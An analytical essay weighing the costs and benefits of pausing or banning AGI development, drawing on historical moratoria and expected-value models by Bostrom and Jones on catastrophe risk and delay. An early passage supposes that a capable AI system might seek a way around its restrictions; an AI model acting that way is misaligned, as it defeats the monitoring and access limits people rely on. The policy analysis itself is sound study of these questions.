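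The pauses that ended are evidence against the first step. Scientists resumed recombinant DNA research under precautions after Asilomar, and the US government resumed funding gain-of-function research under case-by-case review, both without first proving the work safe. Governments could accept something similar for AI, such as close monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

But precautions are harder to trust with AI, because a capable system might look for a way around its restrictions, whereas a weakened bacterium doesn't try to get out of its flask. Biologists could also learn from small, contained experiments, but a small model may not behave like a large one. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for the most capable systems than for modest ones.

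How long a pause lasts also depends on who can end it. Scientists ended the DNA pause themselves, and officials could restore funding for virus research without a new law. A statutory pause lasts until its conditions are met or Congress repeals it. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once the new department had its staff and rules, so ending it would not require proof that AI was safe. The department would have to consider proof of safety afterwards, when deciding whether to approve each system.

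Barnett cites Germany as an example of a pause that lengthened, because Merkel's first moratorium was supposed to last three months. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had only recently agreed to keep some reactors open longer. The moratorium returned Germany to a policy that already had wide support, so it is weak evidence that pauses lengthen on their own.

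Germany is better evidence that bans become harder to reverse. In 2015, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. A majority now think it was wrong, according to Realtid's *Tyskland kan slå igång kärnkraften igen*, but parliament has no majority for changing the law. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers and other experts consider a restart technically feasible. Even with quick decisions, the reactors might not run again until the early 2030s, and the work gets more expensive as dismantling continues and trained staff leave. An AI company could keep a copy of its models at almost no cost, but it would also lose staff.

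Barnett's list of lasting bans includes the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 and led to a treaty in 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. The treaty allowed underground tests, so neither country had to give up developing weapons. Bans on human cloning have lasted partly because few people want to clone anyone. A ban on AGI would have far more opponents, including companies that had lost a market and patients who hoped for a cure.

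Barnett notes later in the essay that the price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even if an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices could cancel out the increase in about a decade. He concludes that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. A pause might therefore last many years past its planned end without being permanent.

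A small chance of a long ban can account for most of the expected length of a short pause. Suppose Congress intends a pause to last two years, but there is a 20% chance that it lasts twenty. The expected length is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 years,

of which four years come from the unlikely case. If research stops during the ban, AGI could be delayed by about as long. A fixed end date would reduce the risk, because Congress would have to vote to continue the pause instead of having to vote to end it.

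The 20% figure is only an illustration. Barnett names about half a dozen well-known moratoriums, and short pauses that caused little trouble are easy to forget. His list shows that both outcomes happen, but it is too small and selective to show how likely each is.

### Which bans economists study

The same problem affects studies of cost. Economists choose to study a restriction when they suspect it did harm. Suppose governments restrict 100 technologies, 80 dangerous and 20 safe. If economists study only the restrictions on the safe ones, every published case will describe a mistake, even though governments were right four times out of five.

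Golden Rice and the German reactors can therefore help us estimate how much we lose from a mistaken ban, but not how often bans are mistaken. They may even exaggerate the usual loss, since researchers have little reason to write about a ban that did little harm. Collecting only cases like thalidomide would give the opposite impression, that caution is always beneficial.

To find out how often governments make this mistake, researchers would have to list all the restrictions from some period before looking at how any of them turned out. They would still struggle with lasting bans, because it stays unclear whether the banned technology was safe. We might also learn little about AI from a good record for ordinary technologies. If most new drugs that regulators delay turn out to be harmless, it doesn't follow that most superintelligent systems would be.

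### How far the comparison with AI holds

The cost of the Indian and German bans depended on the alternatives people had. Germany lost a great deal because coal replaced much of its nuclear power, and would have lost much less if wind and solar had replaced it instead. Indian children could have taken vitamin A supplements, but many never received them. The cost of an AI ban would likewise depend on how well existing models and human researchers could do the work that AGI would have done.

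The people who lose from a ban often don't know that they have lost. Deschenes suggests that Germans supported the nuclear phase-out partly because a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while nobody can say which deaths from air pollution a particular coal plant caused. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) makes a similar point about France, where road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year but plane and train crashes cause more emotion. A ban on AGI could likewise remain popular even if it caused very large losses, because no patient could know that AGI would have cured her.

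The drug law resembles the licensing that would follow the Sanders–Casar pause more than the pause itself. It made every new drug slower and more expensive to approve without banning any, and Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs fell by about 60%. AI developers might also abandon useful systems that were too expensive to get approved. The 60% figure doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on how much it cost to test drugs in the 1960s and how much companies could earn from them.

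The comparison is weakest on scale. Germany's phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of its output. In most of the credible growth models, the loss from a five-year delay to AGI is 5% to 30% of output. The German government closed one source of electricity while the rest of the economy carried on, and other plants could supply the power. AGI might improve almost every industry and field of research at once, so there might be no substitute for it.

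No one has observed the gains from AGI either. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha knew how much electricity the closed reactors had produced, and Wesseler and Zilberman knew how many healthy years Indian children were losing. Both teams had to guess what would have happened without the restriction, but the technology was known. Anyone making such an estimate for AGI also has to guess what the technology could do, and the earlier cases can't be used to check that guess.

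## Weighing the cost of a mistaken ban against the risk

A legislature has to vote on a ban before anyone knows whether the systems are safe. It can still compare the mistake of banning safe systems with the mistake of allowing dangerous ones if it has a rough idea of how much harm each would do and how likely a catastrophe is.

### The break-even risk

Let B be the cost if safe, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and p the probability of a catastrophe without the ban. The ban has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B and averts expected harm of p × H. The two are equal when

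p = B / (B + H).

In the earlier example, a ban forfeits benefits worth 100 units if the systems are safe, and the chance that they are safe is 70%, so the expected loss is 70 units. If a catastrophe would do 900 units of harm, the ban averts an expected 0.3 × 900 = 270 units. The ban breaks even at a risk of 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%, and does more good than harm at any higher risk.

If a ban prevents only a share e of catastrophes, the break-even risk rises to B / (B + eH), which is 18% in this example when e is one half. A ban in one country might prevent few catastrophes, because foreign laboratories could still cause them. It would also forfeit less, because those laboratories could still deliver many of the benefits.

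### Now or never

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because refusing to launch isn't safe either. Everyone alive today will die within decades if medicine doesn't improve dramatically.

In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch at once or never. People have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so B is 1,360 years per person and H is 40. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of death is below

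1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 / 60, or 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would go back up to 67%.

Most of the 97% comes from years that people would live centuries from now. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, which lowers the limit to 44%.

The risk needed to justify a temporary pause that works is also much lower. Suppose five more years of research would make superintelligence completely safe. On Bostrom's assumptions, people would then have about 1,240 years left on average, compared with 1,400 if a launch today went well. Pausing is better if the risk of launching today is above 1 − 1,240 / 1,400, or 11%. At the world's actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 3%. The prospect of a very long life is a strong reason to launch eventually, but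 it also means people would lose far more if a launch went wrong.

### How long to wait

Research is more likely to reduce the risk gradually. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and calculates how long a wait would give people alive today the longest life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
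| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Under Bostrom's assumptions, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points. The chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch is only a little over 1%, because 2.5% of people die each year in his model and about half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to about 19%. Another year would lower it by about two points, roughly equal to the chance of dying and missing a successful launch, so it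 is time to launch.

The waits are longest when safety research is slow but still useful, because very fast research soon makes the risk small, and waiting achieves little when research is very slow.

But the results are very sensitive to the death rate, which Bostrom sets too high for short delays. At the actual rate of 0.76%, the same equations lengthen the eight-month wait in the table to about 11 years and the 9.4-year wait to 20. Allowing for ageing would shorten these waits somewhat, but much of the apparent case for haste still comes from an unrealistic death rate.

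Discounting also favours waiting. At 3% a year, the eight months become 2.6 years. With a risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. When safety research is fast, discounting makes almost no difference. A better quality of life after launch favours launching sooner. If life became twice as good, someone who discounts at 3% and faces a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year would wait 6.7 years instead of 11.3.

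Bostrom's later models assume that researchers will learn fastest once they have an AGI to study. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and then more slowly. If AGI existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years, exactly the length of the first two periods combined. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely.

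The proposed laws would halt work before AGI exists, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's plan to pause once it arrives. In his model, a year of waiting before AGI lowers the risk by only 5% or 10%, much less than a year of waiting just after it arrives. But he chose these rates as illustrations and did not base them on measurements. His plan also depends on companies holding back a finished and extremely valuable product.

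When the model includes safety tests, the best length for the pause depends on their results. In a scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. A pause of fixed length can't adjust to test results, and neither can the Sanders–Casar pause, because its end depends on staffing and rules.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and lists more than a dozen ways it could. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to support a later one that would have helped. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. Like Matthew Barnett, he worries about a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends, and about a pause that never ends. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company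 spends its head start on safety, because it ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that the lead is only a few months.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that several of these dangers are ways for a pause to fail, and that a successful pause would avoid them. But legislators have to vote without knowing whether the pause will succeed, so they should still weigh the chance that it fails.

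### How much risk extra income can justify

Bostrom counts years of life but not income. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 compared with $40,000). The risk therefore costs them the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% they gain, so they should use the AI.

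In Jones's model, people have more to lose by dying as they get richer, and they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. These results assume a 1% risk of extinction each year. A 2% yearly risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the roughly 10% a year that the AI adds, so in both cases they should never start. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration.

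In his second model, people face a single risk when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Value of each doubling of income | Growth of 10% | Unlimited income at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
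| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited income adds little in the second and third rows. In the second, a year of life is worth 6 units at today's income and 7 with unlimited income, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a year of life. Ordinary growth would provide part of that extra unit anyway.

Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk much more than economic growth does. Halving the death rate gives people more years to enjoy, and those years don't lose value because people are already rich. A lower risk of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe. If Jones is right, the medical benefits of AGI are a much stronger reason to accept a substantial risk than the economic benefits are.

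Economists disagree about which row is right. The first uses the same assumption as the earlier comparison of income gains for rich and poor people. Jones finds it unappealing here because it implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited income. He also notes that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people consider the chance of extinction worse.

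### What a year of delay has to achieve

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000. In his main estimate, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for about a decade to reduce the risk. In most of his scenarios, the figure is at least 1%, even though he gives no weight to future generations. Spending is not worthwhile if the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

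A pause is another way to reduce risk, so we can evaluate it by the same method. Sytsma's median estimate implies that each year of delay to safe AGI costs about 0.4 of a year's GDP, or $34,000 per American. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if the delay reduces each person's risk of death by at least 0.34 percentage points. The delay would also have to offset the deaths that safe AGI would have prevented. About 0.89% of people in Northern America die each year, so if AI-driven medicine would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by another 0.45 points. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the additional reduction would be 0.09 points.

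A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile for Americans if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. These figures are somewhat too high, because most people who die during a delay are old, and because people lose much less from a delay if the AI would not have been safe. But if lost output is near the top of Sytsma's range, it would take a reduction of about three points to offset that loss alone.

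Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, a year of safety research would have to remove between a twelfth and a sixth of the risk to justify a year's delay. At 10%, it would have to remove half that share. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and knowing this may matter more than estimating GDP more precisely.

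### Harm that nobody can undo

According to Jones, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay a technology with large costs and benefits if the costs are partly irreversible. Suppose, for example, that a technology would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it would instead do 300 units of harm. Adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 units on average. If two years of study would reveal whether it is safe, waiting would give up two years of benefits but avoid the harm, which is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 units on average.

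If people could switch off a dangerous version after it had done only 10 units of harm, adopting the technology now would be worth 78 and waiting would be a mistake. Being able to reverse the decision matters as much as the odds. A legislature can repeal a ban on AGI, even though repeal wouldn't bring back people who died in the meantime, but nobody could undo human extinction.

The argument also requires that people learn more about whether AGI is safe during the ban. If researchers can find this out only by studying an AGI, as Bostrom partly believes, a ban on building one might end without an answer.

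### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today, which makes delay look much worse than it does if future generations count too. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. If humanity could survive for a billion years, a ten-year delay would take away a hundred-millionth of its future, while raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would take away a hundredth on average, a million times as much.

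This is a strong argument for a long pause but a weak one for a permanent ban. Under a permanent ban, future generations would also go without AGI's benefits and remain exposed to any other dangers it could have helped them avoid.

Bostrom told critics that he doesn't think only the interests of existing people matter, and that he wanted to examine one part of a complicated moral question at a time. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. One defender of his paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But the same people may care a great deal about their grandchildren, which is enough to change the paper's results.

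A commenter calculated that, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years for advanced AI instead of eight months. They would still expect to live about another thousand years.

### Harm and consent

Someone might object that a ban only fails to help patients, rather than harming them. When a scientist retires a year before she would have found a cure, we don't say that she killed the people who needed it. But if AI kills people, its developers have clearly harmed them, and many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to let one happen.

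A law that forces scientists to stop is a harder case. If a man with a gun keeps a surgeon away from her patient, he is at least partly responsible for the patient's death. A government that bans AGI likewise prevents other people from finding cures. But the surgeon is ready to operate, while nobody knows which cures AGI would find. The government is also acting to protect the same patients from another danger.

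A moderate version of the objection gives forgone benefits less weight than harms but still counts them. If harms count three times as much, the break-even risk in the first example falls from 10% to 100 / (100 + 3 × 900), or about 4%. Ignoring forgone benefits would justify a ban on any technology with the slightest risk, including most medicines.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises a different moral objection, that nobody has asked people whether they want to take the gamble. A surgical patient agrees to an operation that endangers only him, but a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

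Bostrom answers that his analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it. That is fair, but it leaves open who should choose. Consent alone can't settle the matter, because people who would die waiting for a cure haven't consented to a ban either. Häggström's position is still reasonable, because a majority can reverse a pause but not a launch that kills everyone. However, a majority could outvote the old and the sick, who have the most to gain from an early launch.

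Häggström also argues that Bostrom ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if offered a chance to live to 1,000 in return for a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would think the offer was a joke and wouldn't accept even a 1% risk. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But he is right that Bostrom's most striking results depend on preferences few people have. With no safety progress, Bostrom's basic model favours launching at a 95% risk, but with a discount rate of 3%, it doesn't favour launching even at a 50% risk.

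Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom can argue for haste and then, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and fears that politicians and AI executives will take the conclusions literally. Bostrom does state that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he concedes that people may quote it carelessly. Possible misuse is a good reason to state the assumptions beside the 97%, but it doesn't make the calculation wrong.

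### If catastrophe is nearly certain

Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no end date, regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. For anyone who agrees with them, the cost of a mistaken ban hardly matters, because at a 99% risk the expected cost is only 1% of what safe superintelligence would have provided. That risk is above even the 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model, so by his figures people would live longer if nobody ever launched superintelligence.

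Better estimates of GDP or medical progress are therefore unlikely to change their minds, but evidence about whether people can control advanced AI might. Bostrom adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. His model gives a wait of 16 years if a 99% risk falls by a tenth each year, and 58 years if it falls by only 0.1%.

People who are almost certain that superintelligence would be catastrophic still have reason to consider the cost of banning safe systems when they decide how much else to ban. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone may also be 99% sure that a program for predicting the shapes of proteins would not. A law that banned both would give up almost the full value of the protein program.

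### An early AGI date

If AGI is close, a ban with a fixed end date delays it for longer, so more of its benefits are lost. But an early arrival also leaves less time for safety research, so AGI would be more dangerous without the ban. Suppose the risk is 40% at the start of 2027 and research reduces it by a tenth each year, with or without a ban that runs until 2037.

| AGI without a ban (start of year) | Delay | Risk without the ban | Risk with the ban | Fall in risk |
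|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9 years | 36% | 14% | 22 points |
| 2033 | 4 years | 21% | 14% | 7 points |
| 2040 | None | 10% | 10% | None |

Each year of delay counts as 0.8 points of added risk, so the ban's delay is as bad as about seven points if AGI would have come in 2028 and about three if it would have come in 2033. The ban is worth having in both cases, by a wider margin in the 2028 case. If research reduced the risk by only 2% a year, the ban would lower it by 6.5 points in the 2028 case and 2.7 in the 2033 case, roughly offsetting the harm from the delay.

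In Bostrom's models, if the risk from AGI is 80% today, the best pause after it arrives is 6.3 years if it arrives immediately. If it arrives in ten years, the best pause is 1.3 years, because a decade of research has already made it safer.

Someone who believes the November forecast of AGI by about 2028 should therefore expect a ban to cause a longer delay and a greater loss of benefits, but also has more reason to want one if safety research can make good use of the time. If the ban stops all AI research, the delay is ten years in every row, however early the forecast date. But such a ban might also stop much of the safety research, and AGI could be almost as dangerous in 2038 as it would have been in 2028.
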